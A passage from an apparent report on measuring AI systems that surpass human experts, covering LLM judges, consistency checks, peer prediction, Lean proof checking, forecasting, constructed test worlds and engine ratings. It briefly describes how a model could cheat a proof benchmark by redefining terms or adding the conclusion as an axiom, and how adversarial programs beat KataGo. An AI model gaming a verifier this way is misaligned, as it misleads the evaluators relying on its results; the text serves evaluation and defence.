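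Counting mistakes shows why. The judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model. The judge's mistakes are the wrong answers it accepts and the right answers it rejects, while the model's mistakes are all of its wrong answers, whether the judge accepts or rejects them. Because the wrong answers the judge accepts count in both totals, the judge must reject at least as many right answers as wrong ones, so at most half of its rejections are correct.

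The first bracket in the formula for r² therefore can't exceed 0.5, and the second can't exceed 1. Requiring the judge to be right at least half the time excludes a judge that is nearly always wrong, which someone could turn into an excellent judge by reversing its verdicts.

The limit matters more as models improve. In the next table, the judge is still right 90% of the time, as in the example, and only the model changes.

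| Model's true accuracy | Share of rejected answers that are wrong | Value of one trusted label |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 86% | 2.71 |
| 80% | 69% | 2.14 |
| 90% | 50% | 1.64 |
| 95% | 32% | 1.34 |
| 99% | 8% | 1.07 |

When the model is 99% accurate, nearly all the judge's rejections are false alarms, and 500 labels used with the judge are only as informative as about 535 without it. A judge can also be right most of the time without saving any labels. For example, a judge that accepts every answer is right about this model 99% of the time, but its verdicts provide no information.

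In practice, judges save fewer labels than the theorem allows. Dorner and colleagues tested them on the MMLU exam questions and on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 and human experts compared chatbots' responses. With yes/no verdicts, the value of a label exceeded two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MMLU it was often well below two. Letting judges give probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts helped, but the value stayed below two when the judge was weaker than the model being tested.

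A judge can save more expert labels when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, it can cut the number of expert labels needed by up to a factor of four, rather than two. The theorem also applies to human raters. When crowdworkers are less accurate than a model, even an unlimited number of their ratings can at most double the value of a set of expert labels.

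### When the judge shares the model's mistakes

A judge whose errors resemble the model's can be much less useful than its accuracy suggests. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes/no questions, gets 80 right, and marks models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A gets the same 80 right and ten more. Model B gets all of A's 90 right and five more.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers shared with the judge | Score from the judge |
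|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| B | 95 | 5 | 85 |
| Perfect model | 100 | 0 | 80 |

The judge ranks the models in exactly the reverse of their true order. Dorner and colleagues prove that this always happens with yes/no questions if every model is right wherever the judge is right. They cite earlier research in which image and text classifiers came close to meeting this condition, with better classifiers mostly keeping the weaker ones' right answers and adding more. In a less artificial test, they had Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, supply the answer key for ten leading models. The resulting ranking differed greatly from the true one, though it wasn't fully reversed.

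They also tested an artificial judge that gave the right answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random. It preserved the order of the models almost perfectly. For ranking models on a large test, whether a judge's errors are independent can therefore matter more than how accurate the judge is.

Trusted labels can still correct a judge that shares the model's mistakes, but the judge then adds almost no precision. For Model A, r² is only 0.012, so 500 labels combined with the judge give an estimate about as precise as 506 labels alone. Dorner and colleagues show that if the model is right wherever the judge is, and the judge is more than 50% accurate, adding the judge can never improve precision by more than having 12.5% more labels would.

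### Using what is already known about a judge

The limit of two exists because benchmark makers have to measure the judge's error rates again for every new model. If they already knew those rates exactly, the judge's verdicts would be far more useful. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) give a formula for this case in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. With n labelled answers and N answers marked only by the judge, each label is worth 1 + (N/n)r² labels used without the judge. For the judge with r² = 0.39, 500 labelled answers and 10,000 others, each label is worth 8.8, compared with 1.59 when the error rates are unknown.

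The judge's rates may differ for a new model. Suppose earlier tests showed that the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A new model answers 90% of questions correctly, but its mistakes are more convincing. The judge still accepts 90% of its right answers but now accepts 40% of its wrong ones, so it accepts 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85% of the model's answers overall. Correcting this with the old rates gives an estimated accuracy of (85% − 10%)/(90% − 10%) = 93.75%, which is nearly four points too high, and collecting more verdicts won't reduce this error.

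Shen and colleagues propose a compromise in which the labelled answers set a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates. For instance, if the judge caught 45 of 50 labelled failures, their method would restrict its true detection rate to roughly 83–93%. The method then finds the combination of model accuracy and judge error rates within these ranges that best explains all the data. The ranges narrow with more labels. The method reduces random variation but can introduce a small bias, so the theorem about unbiased estimates doesn't apply to it.

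The improvement was modest in experiments on toxic comments and unsafe responses. The average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with other methods that also combined labels and a judge. A version that grouped answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. The method still needs trusted labels, but if the error comes mainly from chance, a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 1.4 times as many.

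### Looking for contradictions

Even when nobody can provide trusted labels, someone may be able to show that two of a model's answers can't both be right. For example, a team has to get through the group stage to win a World Cup. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one of those forecasts must be wrong, and we can tell this without knowing how good the team is.

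Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this idea into a general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They look for questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then check whether the model's answers are related in the same way. If they aren't, at least one answer is wrong.

They first tested Leela, the superhuman chess program. It rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and several changes to a position should leave this rating the same:

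- **Rotation and reflection.** If there are no pawns and neither side can castle, turning or reflecting the board changes nothing.
- **Swapped colours.** If White and Black exchange positions and it becomes the other player's turn, the player to move has the same chances as before.
- **Forced moves.** When a player has only one legal move, making it doesn't change the expected result.
- **Recommended moves.** The rating should also stay about the same after the move that the program itself considers best.

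The table shows how often Leela's ratings differed by more than a given amount.

| Test | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped colours | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare but could be serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because White could force checkmate. Contradiction rates aren't directly comparable across tests, partly because the rotation test used the largest difference across several versions of each position.

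Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that searched for positions with large contradictions found up to nine times as many severe ones as random sampling did. As models improve, random testing may find no contradictions even when a targeted search still would.

Fluri and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast future events. They measured violations on a scale from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong.

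| Test | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question should not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts of a record or running total should not move backwards over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities should obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

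Bayes' rule requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A), since both are the chance that A and B both happen. Suppose a model's forecasts make one product 12% and the other 20%. Fluri and colleagues take the square root of the difference, √0.08 = 0.28, which counts as a strong violation. On this test, a difference of just over four percentage points between the products is a strong violation, while the first two tests require a difference of more than 20 points. This may partly explain why GPT-4 did so much worse on Bayes' rule.

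In the third experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. The researchers also showed it altered versions of each criminal record, some worse and some better. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail for the original record but granted it for a worse one. Whatever the right bail policy is, an additional crime shouldn't help a suspect get bail.

### What a consistent model may still get wrong

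Contradictions set an upper limit on a model's accuracy. If a model contradicts itself on 10% of separate pairs of answers, at least 5% of all the answers are wrong. Contradictions don't set a lower limit, because all the remaining answers could be wrong too.

For example, a forecaster who always answers 50% passes all three probability tests and would score better on them than GPT-4, even though the forecasts contain no information. Their probabilities that an event will and won't happen add up to 100%, rewording a question never changes their answer, and Bayes' rule holds because both sides of the equation are 50% × 50%. Similarly, a chess program that rates every position 0 passes all four chess tests, and a judge who refuses bail to everyone never contradicts themselves in the bail test.

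More tests can expose these strategies. If a forecaster gives Argentina, Brazil and France each a 50% chance of winning the same World Cup, the total is 150%, which is impossible. But someone who believed that Argentina was certain to win, and drew every conclusion correctly from that, would pass every possible test of this kind, and only the result of the tournament could show that they were wrong.

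Training a model to pass consistency tests may also improve its test results more than its forecasts. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to restate each question in its opposite form and answer both forms together. The rate of strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on the first forecasting test, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on rewording and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. These changes are uncertain because there were only 104 sets of reworded questions and 51 for Bayes' rule, but they are no evidence that consistency on one test carries over to the others.

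Consistency tests are therefore better for finding faults than for ranking models. The more capable model was usually more consistent in these experiments, so a ranking by consistency might be roughly right if nobody had trained the models for the tests. But Fluri and colleagues found no reliable relation between consistency and strength across chess programs with different designs.

### Predicting another model's answers

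Peer prediction is a family of scoring methods originally designed for surveys and reviews whose answers nobody can check. These methods give an answer a higher score when it makes another source's answer easier to predict.

Suppose Models A and B answer the same yes/no questions. The right answer is "yes" half the time, and neither model favours "yes" or "no", so an observer who hasn't seen A's answer gives B a 50% chance of saying "yes". If both models are 80% accurate and their mistakes are independent, they agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. After A says "yes", the observer can raise B's chance of saying "yes" to 68%.

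A's reward can be how much its answer reduces the observer's surprisal at B's answer on average, measured in bits as in the reading experiments. If A always says "yes", the observer learns nothing about B and A gets no reward. Simple agreement would be a worse measure, because two models that always said "yes" would agree perfectly.

The next table keeps B at 80% accuracy and varies the model that receives the reward.

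| Model | Accuracy | Same answer as B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Independent mistakes | 80% | 68% | 0.10 bits |
| Independent mistakes | 95% | 77% | 0.22 bits |
| No mistakes | 100% | 80% | 0.28 bits |
| Shares three quarters of B's mistakes | 80% | 90% | 0.53 bits |

As long as a model's mistakes are independent of B's, its reward keeps rising with its accuracy, even far above B's level. A weaker model can therefore help rank stronger ones without an answer key. In the last row, however, a model that shares most of B's mistakes gets nearly twice the reward of a perfect model.

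Two models could share mistakes because both tend to say "yes" to confidently worded questions. Each model's answers would then help predict the other's even when both are wrong. The reward is also the same for a model that is right 95% of the time and one that is wrong 95% of the time, because an observer can predict another model's answers equally well from either one. To tell them apart, someone has to know that the models are right more often than not.

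As with critics, adding models doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. Any of them acting as judge will accept the wrong answer, and if they make the mistake consistently, they will also pass the consistency tests.

A trusted label can reveal a mistake that the models share, because it doesn't depend on the models' answers. If a shared mistake affects 2% of answers, someone who checks 149 random answers has a 95% chance of finding at least one example. If it affects only 0.2%, they would have to check about 1,500 for the same chance, and they would still need a reliable way to tell whether each answer is wrong.

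## Ground truth from proofs, real outcomes and constructed worlds

Some questions have answers that nobody has to judge. A program can check a mathematical proof, a forecast can be compared with what happened, and the designer of an artificial world knows its rules. A benchmark that relies on any of these can score a system that outperforms every expert, and it can expose a mistake that all the models and judges share. People still choose and word the questions, and they can make errors in doing so.

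### What a proof checker verifies

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. Its core program, the kernel, checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier steps, results already proved and a few basic axioms. The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, so it checks one that no mathematician can follow as strictly as a short one.

The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose a benchmark problem is to prove or disprove Fermat's last theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. If the person who translates this into Lean forgets the word "positive", the model can disprove the statement with 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would correctly accept this trivial disproof, and the model would get credit for it.

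A model might also cheat, for instance by redefining a term to make the statement trivially true or by adding the conclusion as an axiom. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how a program called Comparator prevents this. The submitted statement, and every definition it depends on, must match a trusted copy exactly. Comparator allows only Lean's three standard axioms and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. Users can therefore accept a proof without trusting the model, though they must still trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment it runs in.

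Lean checks proofs automatically, but writing a proof in enough detail for it can be a large project. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the written proof took 18 pages and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Most of the extra length came from a known result that the written proof could cite but that nobody had yet added to Lean's library.

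### A verified theorem and an unverified paper

A Lean proof can be correct even if the written proof it supposedly translates is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn this proof into Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

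They found a similar mismatch in a much more important proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and mathematicians had long asked whether their solutions always stay well behaved. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that they don't, and published a paper and a Lean version. One step in the paper bounds a function's size using four more derivatives of another function than appear in the result. The closest Lean theorem uses five, so it is weaker. Another bound differs between the two versions in both its content and its proof.

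Bastounis and colleagues claim only that Lean hasn't verified the paper, not that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Lean proof is enough for a benchmark that measures only whether a model settled the question, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative bound still has to check the paper.

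A mismatch between the formal statement and the original question is more serious for a benchmark. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that this part of particle physics has a sound mathematical definition. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code with its assessment. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence. Under the official description of the prize problem, this form counts only if the solver also proves further properties of the theory. If Woit is right, the Lean proof could be correct without solving the prize problem. Checking this requires someone who understands both the physics and the formal statement.

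### Human referees and First Proof

Before any of these announcements, a group of mathematicians started First Proof, a test in which people judge the written proofs. They collected ten problems that they or their colleagues had solved in their research but not published, so the solutions weren't available to models. In February 2026, AI companies and the public had a week to try the problems.

In the first round of First Proof, AI models together solved at least six of the ten problems, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*. The round had no funding and no formal grading process. The Sociable reports that in the organisers' own trials, AI systems produced confidently worded proofs for all ten problems, but only two survived expert review. OpenAI also tried all ten with an internal model, and noted in *Our First Proof submissions*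 (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without experts.

The second round, in June, was a proper experiment. Abouzaid and Srivastava (2026) published ten new problems in *First Proof Second Batch*, together with the human solutions, the models' solutions and the referees' reports. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves and received 39 solutions. Thirty experts reviewed these without knowing their source, with two or three referees per solution. Seven of the ten problems got at least one passing grade. The best system scored 6 out of 10, as Castelvecchi reported in *Nature*.

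Referees can assess things that a proof checker doesn't. They judged whether the ideas were new, the explanation clear and the citations accurate, and they could ask for revisions instead of accepting or rejecting a proof. This is useful for research but makes the score less exact. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best model got "six or seven" answers basically correct.

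Referees have to repeat this work for every new model. Two or three reports on each of 39 solutions comes to about 80 to 120 reports. They also have to understand the proofs, which gets harder as models use longer or less familiar arguments.

### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, produced largely by an unreleased model. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. If the results are spread evenly over the manuscripts, about 420 manuscripts have no Lean proof. Assigning two or three referees to each of these, as First Proof did, would take 840 to 1,260 reports.

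A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The mistake invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A faithful version of the argument in Lean would have failed to check. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, assumptions and citations.

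By late November, mathematicians had not judged the collection as a whole. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of it to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the unformalised proofs would contain errors, perhaps serious ones. Some results have stronger support. OpenAI's release solved many of the problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, and Epoch AI links to the Lean proofs as well as the papers.

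The three withdrawals are a poor estimate of the error rate, because nobody has reported checking a random sample of the manuscripts. The release also doesn't show how often the model succeeds. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

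Lean can't show that a result is new, either. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes ten other results that OpenAI had published in August, each with a formal proof. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

### Problems that nobody has solved

FrontierMath Erdős avoids selective reporting by fixing the questions and the budget in advance. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website cataloguing problems posed by Paul Erdős, chose those that seemed hardest and most interesting from the 652 still open. The selection consists of 68 formal conjectures. A model gets one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and must prove or disprove it in Lean.

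In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI also gave Astra extra attempts with larger budgets and different settings, which don't count towards the score. Across all attempts, it solved five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
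| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. The score depends on the budget as well as the model, since every solution to problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300. It also depends on skill at writing Lean, because a model that finds a correct argument but can't formalise it in time gets no credit. The score may therefore substantially understate the model's mathematical ability.

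The benchmark has no answer key that could be wrong, and a model can't have memorised a solution that doesn't exist. But it still relies on Bloom's review of the formal statements, 18 of which an AI system had written, and on someone correctly judging that each problem was open. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. On Bloom's website, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Mistaking a solved problem for an open one would make an old result look new, though the proof would still be correct.

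The models are hard to compare because they solved so few problems. A model with a 4% chance of solving each problem would score zero about 6% of the time, so the four models that solved nothing may differ in ability. If two equally good models solved two problems between them, one of them would solve both about half the time. The repeated attempts are better evidence that Astra's result was not luck, because Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four.

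The score also has no clear scale. If one model solves 10% of the problems and another 20%, the second isn't necessarily twice as capable, because nobody knows how much harder the extra problems were. Item response theory can't help much with the 63 problems Astra never solved, since failures show only that a problem is hard for these models. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that some of the 63 may have surprisingly simple solutions. A conjecture could even be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms.

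Three of the 68 conjectures concern the smallest number of colours that can cover a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and there is one conjecture for each value. A proof that the answer is 6 would prove one conjecture and disprove the other two, so a single discovery could earn three points, more than Astra's total score.

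Other benchmarks of open problems ask for an object that a program can test, such as a graph with a given property. The model doesn't have to formalise a proof, but if no such object exists, nobody can solve the task. One such benchmark's makers estimate that 10–40% of its problems are unsolvable for this reason. By contrast, First Proof's problems all have known solutions, so the organisers know roughly how difficult they are for people.

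By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Future models may learn those solutions in training. Epoch AI can exclude problems solved before a model's training data end and compare all models on the rest, but this currently leaves only 51 conjectures, probably the harder ones.

### Forecasts of real events

Some answers that no proof could settle can be checked against real events. Suppose forecaster A gives a bill an 80% chance of passing parliament by June, and forecaster B gives it 60%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

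| Outcome | A's score (80%) | B's score (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| The bill passes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| The bill fails | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

If the true chance is 80%, A made the better forecast but will still get the worse score one time in five. Over many such questions, A averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 and B averages 0.20. In general, if the true chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

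q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term comes from uncertainty in the event, and no forecaster can remove it without better information. The second comes from the forecaster's error, so forecasters do best by reporting their honest estimates. A system that forecasts better than every expert will get a better average score in the long run, even though nobody learns the true probabilities. Someone who always answers 50% passes many consistency tests but scores 0.25 on every question.

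As forecasters get closer to the true probabilities, a benchmark needs many more questions to tell them apart. If every event has an 80% chance of happening, and A always says 80% while B always says 60%, about 125 independent questions give an 80% chance of detecting A's lead at the usual 5% significance level. If B says 75% instead, about 2,000 questions are needed. Fifty questions about the same election also provide much less information than fifty unrelated ones, because one surprise may decide all of them.

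The larger problem is the delay before a forecast can be scored. A forecast about the economy in five years can't be scored until then, when the model will be out of date. Benchmark makers can use questions that resolve within days, but these don't test long-range forecasting. They can also ask a model about events that happened after its training data ends. These answers can be scored immediately, but the test is valid only if nothing in the training data or search results reveals the outcomes.

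People still have to word forecasting questions and sometimes judge what happened. If a question asks whether there will be a ceasefire, someone has to decide whether a truce with occasional shelling counts. Clear rules, written before the outcome is known, make this easier than judging whether a forecast was wise.

### Worlds whose rules the designer knows

A designer can avoid the wait by building a world in which every question has an immediate answer. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built two such worlds for *ExplorationBench* and gave AI systems a misleading manual for each. AlienCode is a small programming language with 31 rules to discover. AlienLogic is a system for writing formal proofs, with 24 altered rules.

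In AlienCode, the command EMIT(100) prints 127, though a reader of the manual would expect 100. A hidden rule changes each number by comparing its binary digits with those of 27, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. In binary, 100 is 1100100 and 27 is 0011011. Every digit differs, so the result is 1111111, which is 127.

A system first reads the manual and some worked examples. It then has four rounds to run experiments it chooses and study the results. After each round, it has to solve 70 new tasks without running anything, and a program marks the answers exactly. Because the designers wrote the rules, they can mark a system that is much better than they are at discovering rules.

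Before exploring, none of the ten systems tested got more than 15.7% of the AlienCode tasks right, so they could not rely on what they already knew. After exploring, Claude Opus 5 reached 89.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 88.1% in the best of three attempts. When systems had the same number of turns to think but couldn't run experiments, they scored between 0.5% and 11.0%.

The ranking depends on how the benchmark combines the three attempts. Claude Opus 5 had the best single result, but GPT-5.6 Sol had the higher average, 79.5% against 73.5%. Kimi K3's attempts ranged from 5.7% to 79.0%.

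An exact score can also combine different abilities. Systems scored about 96–100% on AlienLogic when Zhang and colleagues told them all the rules, compared with 59.5–81.0% after exploring on their own, so most of the lost marks came from failing to discover the rules. In AlienCode, systems often failed even when they knew the relevant rules, solving only 73.4% of the tasks for which they had correctly stated every rule involved.

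These worlds leave out much of what makes science difficult. An AlienCode experiment costs almost nothing and always gives the same result, while real measurements are noisy and some experiments are expensive or impossible to repeat. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't show whether a system can make real scientific discoveries.

### Whether success carries over to other work

The main objection to all these benchmarks is that they cover only tasks with a clear result. A model could become very good at proving theorems without getting better at planning a company's strategy or writing a novel. Developers may widen this gap by training models on tasks that a program can mark, because such tasks are convenient training material.

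OpenAI's manuscripts support this objection. The model that produced them can settle research problems, but mathematicians complained about its writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop". In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. The quality varied, however, and another mathematician thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than before. METR's finding that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement also supports the objection.

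Success in one constructed world may not carry over to another. Across ten systems, the rank correlation between best results in AlienCode and AlienLogic was only 0.35. Gemini 3.8 Flash tied for third in AlienCode and came last in AlienLogic. But with so few systems, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.8, so the true correlation could be quite strong. Eight of the ten also scored within about seven points of each other in AlienLogic, which makes their order there unreliable.

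Defenders of these benchmarks can reply that exact checks can test judgement too. Forecasting questions can concern wars, elections and markets, where good judgement matters. ExplorationBench marks only the final answers, but a system has to decide which experiments are worth running. When the researchers gave each of ten systems the experiments from its own best AlienCode attempt, instead of letting it choose as it went, nine did worse.

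Models also tend to improve at many things together. GPT-6 Astra, the only one of the five models to solve any Erdős problems in the official run, also did far better than its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games. Both tests are marked automatically, so the objection still stands. OpenAI's GDPval results, which also improved quickly in late 2025, are more relevant because professionals judge the work. But companies train their models for office work as well as for mathematics, so progress in both is weak evidence that one skill leads to the other.

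Epoch AI expects progress on Erdős problems to go together with broader mathematical progress to some extent, but warns that the first isn't airtight evidence of the second. A new proof is conclusive evidence that a system could solve that problem under those conditions. Any claim about the system's judgement needs separate evidence, such as trials in which some companies follow a model's advice, others follow a consultant's, and researchers compare the results a few years later.

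## Capability scales that do not use people as the reference

A proof checker can confirm that GPT-6 Astra solved two open Erdős problems and that four other models solved none, but measuring how far apart the models are in ability also requires a scale. Time horizons take their unit from the hours people work on a task, and ARC-AGI-3 scores take theirs from the number of moves people make. Neither unit is available when nobody can do the task, so the scale needs one that doesn't depend on people.

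### Machines that play each other

Chess programs have played far better than people for many years, and ranking them doesn't require a grandmaster's judgement. Enthusiasts run the programs against each other for thousands of games, with similar hardware and thinking time, and publish the results as rating lists. The rules of chess determine who won each game. A draw counts as half a win, and an Elo-type formula turns the scores into ratings.

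Suppose engine A scores 64% against B, and B scores 64% against C. Each of these scores corresponds to a lead of 100 rating points, so A should be 200 points ahead of C and score 76% against it. If A's actual score against C is close to 76%, the ratings summarise the three engines well. An engine that beats A would get a higher rating, so the scale doesn't end at the level of the best human player.

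These ratings describe results within one pool of engines. An engine rated 3,500 on such a list isn't necessarily 700 points stronger than a person with a tournament rating of 2,800, because engines and people play too few games against each other to connect the two rating pools.

The measured gap between two engines depends on the positions their games start from. From the normal starting position, very strong engines may draw nearly every game. If A wins four games out of 100 and draws the rest, it scores 52% and leads B by 14 Elo points. To avoid so many draws, organisers often start games from positions that favour one side and have each engine play both sides. If A wins every game from the better side and draws every game from the worse side, it scores 75% and leads by 191 points. Both leads are correct for the same two engines, so the ratings show that A is stronger but don't give a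 single measure of how much.

### A superhuman program that amateurs can help to beat

A high rating can also hide a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained other programs solely to beat it, and let them use KataGo's network to predict its replies.

The first attacker used 0.13% as much training computation as KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't search ahead, by getting it to pass too early. This ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go.

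The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when passing could still affect the result. A new attacker used a different trick, surrounding and capturing a large ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo failed to defend.

| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| With the rule on passing | No search | 100% |
| With the rule on passing | 4,096 | 95.7% |
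| Original | 10 million | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions. The programs trained to attack it, however, play Go poorly and lose to human amateurs. Human experts learned the programs' second attack and used it to consistently beat several superhuman programs. Further training against the attack did not remove KataGo's underlying weakness. These experiments are several years old, so they don't show how vulnerable current Go programs are.

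An ordinary rating list would not have revealed the problem, because no normal engine plays this way. Game theorists measure such weaknesses by exploitability, which is how much more often the best possible opponent would beat a player than it would beat a perfect player. If both sides play each colour equally often, two perfect players would each win half their games. The 95.7% result therefore means that KataGo's exploitability was at least 45.7 percentage points, on a scale from 0 for a perfect player to 50.

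Exploitability measures how much worse a program does against its best possible opponent than perfect play would. Perfect play scores zero, so the scale doesn't need people as a reference. But Go has about 10¹⁷² possible arrangements of stones, so nobody can calculate the best possible opponent. Attacks on a Go program therefore give only a lower bound on its exploitability. When an attack fails, the program may be sound or the attacker may not have been good enough.

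### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

KataGo beats an amateur, the amateur beats an attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. A rating list cannot represent this cycle, because if A is rated above B and B above C, A must also be rated above C.

The next table shows what happens if all three play each other equally often. The attacker's win rate is close to the measured one, and the other two are invented.

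| Game | Actual win rate of the first player | Win rate that fitted Elo ratings predict |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo against the amateur | 99.9% | 55% |
| Amateur against the attacker | 90% | 45% |
| Attacker against KataGo | 96% | 51% |

The attacker, which can barely play Go, ranks first by about five points. If the pool also included 50 normal engines that all beat the attacker easily, the attacker's rating would fall sharply. KataGo would return to first place, and its rating would barely reflect its weakness to the attacker. Publishing the result for every pair and comparing it with the result predicted from the ratings would reveal the cycle in either pool, but only after someone had built the attacker.

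Cycles may be rare among players that are all trying to play well. Wang and colleagues cite earlier researchers who argued that games like Go have fewer cycles at higher levels of skill. So a rating list can still be a good guide to which normal engine is stronger.

The weakness also doesn't prove that KataGo is a poor player. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that such failures alone don't disprove outstanding general intelligence. By the same reasoning, an excellent result on one kind of task is not evidence of broad ability. The essay rejects the idea that all minds can be ranked on a single line from less to more intelligent. A single rating ranks systems in this way.

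### Joining many tests into one scale

Most work that language models do has no opponent and no rules for winning. Epoch AI instead combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which applies item response theory to whole benchmarks rather than single questions. It estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together.

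A simplified example has one old benchmark and one new one.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not tested |
| B | 88% | 12% |
| C | Not tested | 50% |

On the old benchmark, A's odds of success are even and B's are about 7.4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 7.4 is 2, so B's ability is two units above A's. On the new benchmark, B's odds are 1 to 7.4 and C's are even, so C is two units above B. C is therefore four units above A, although the two systems never took the same test.

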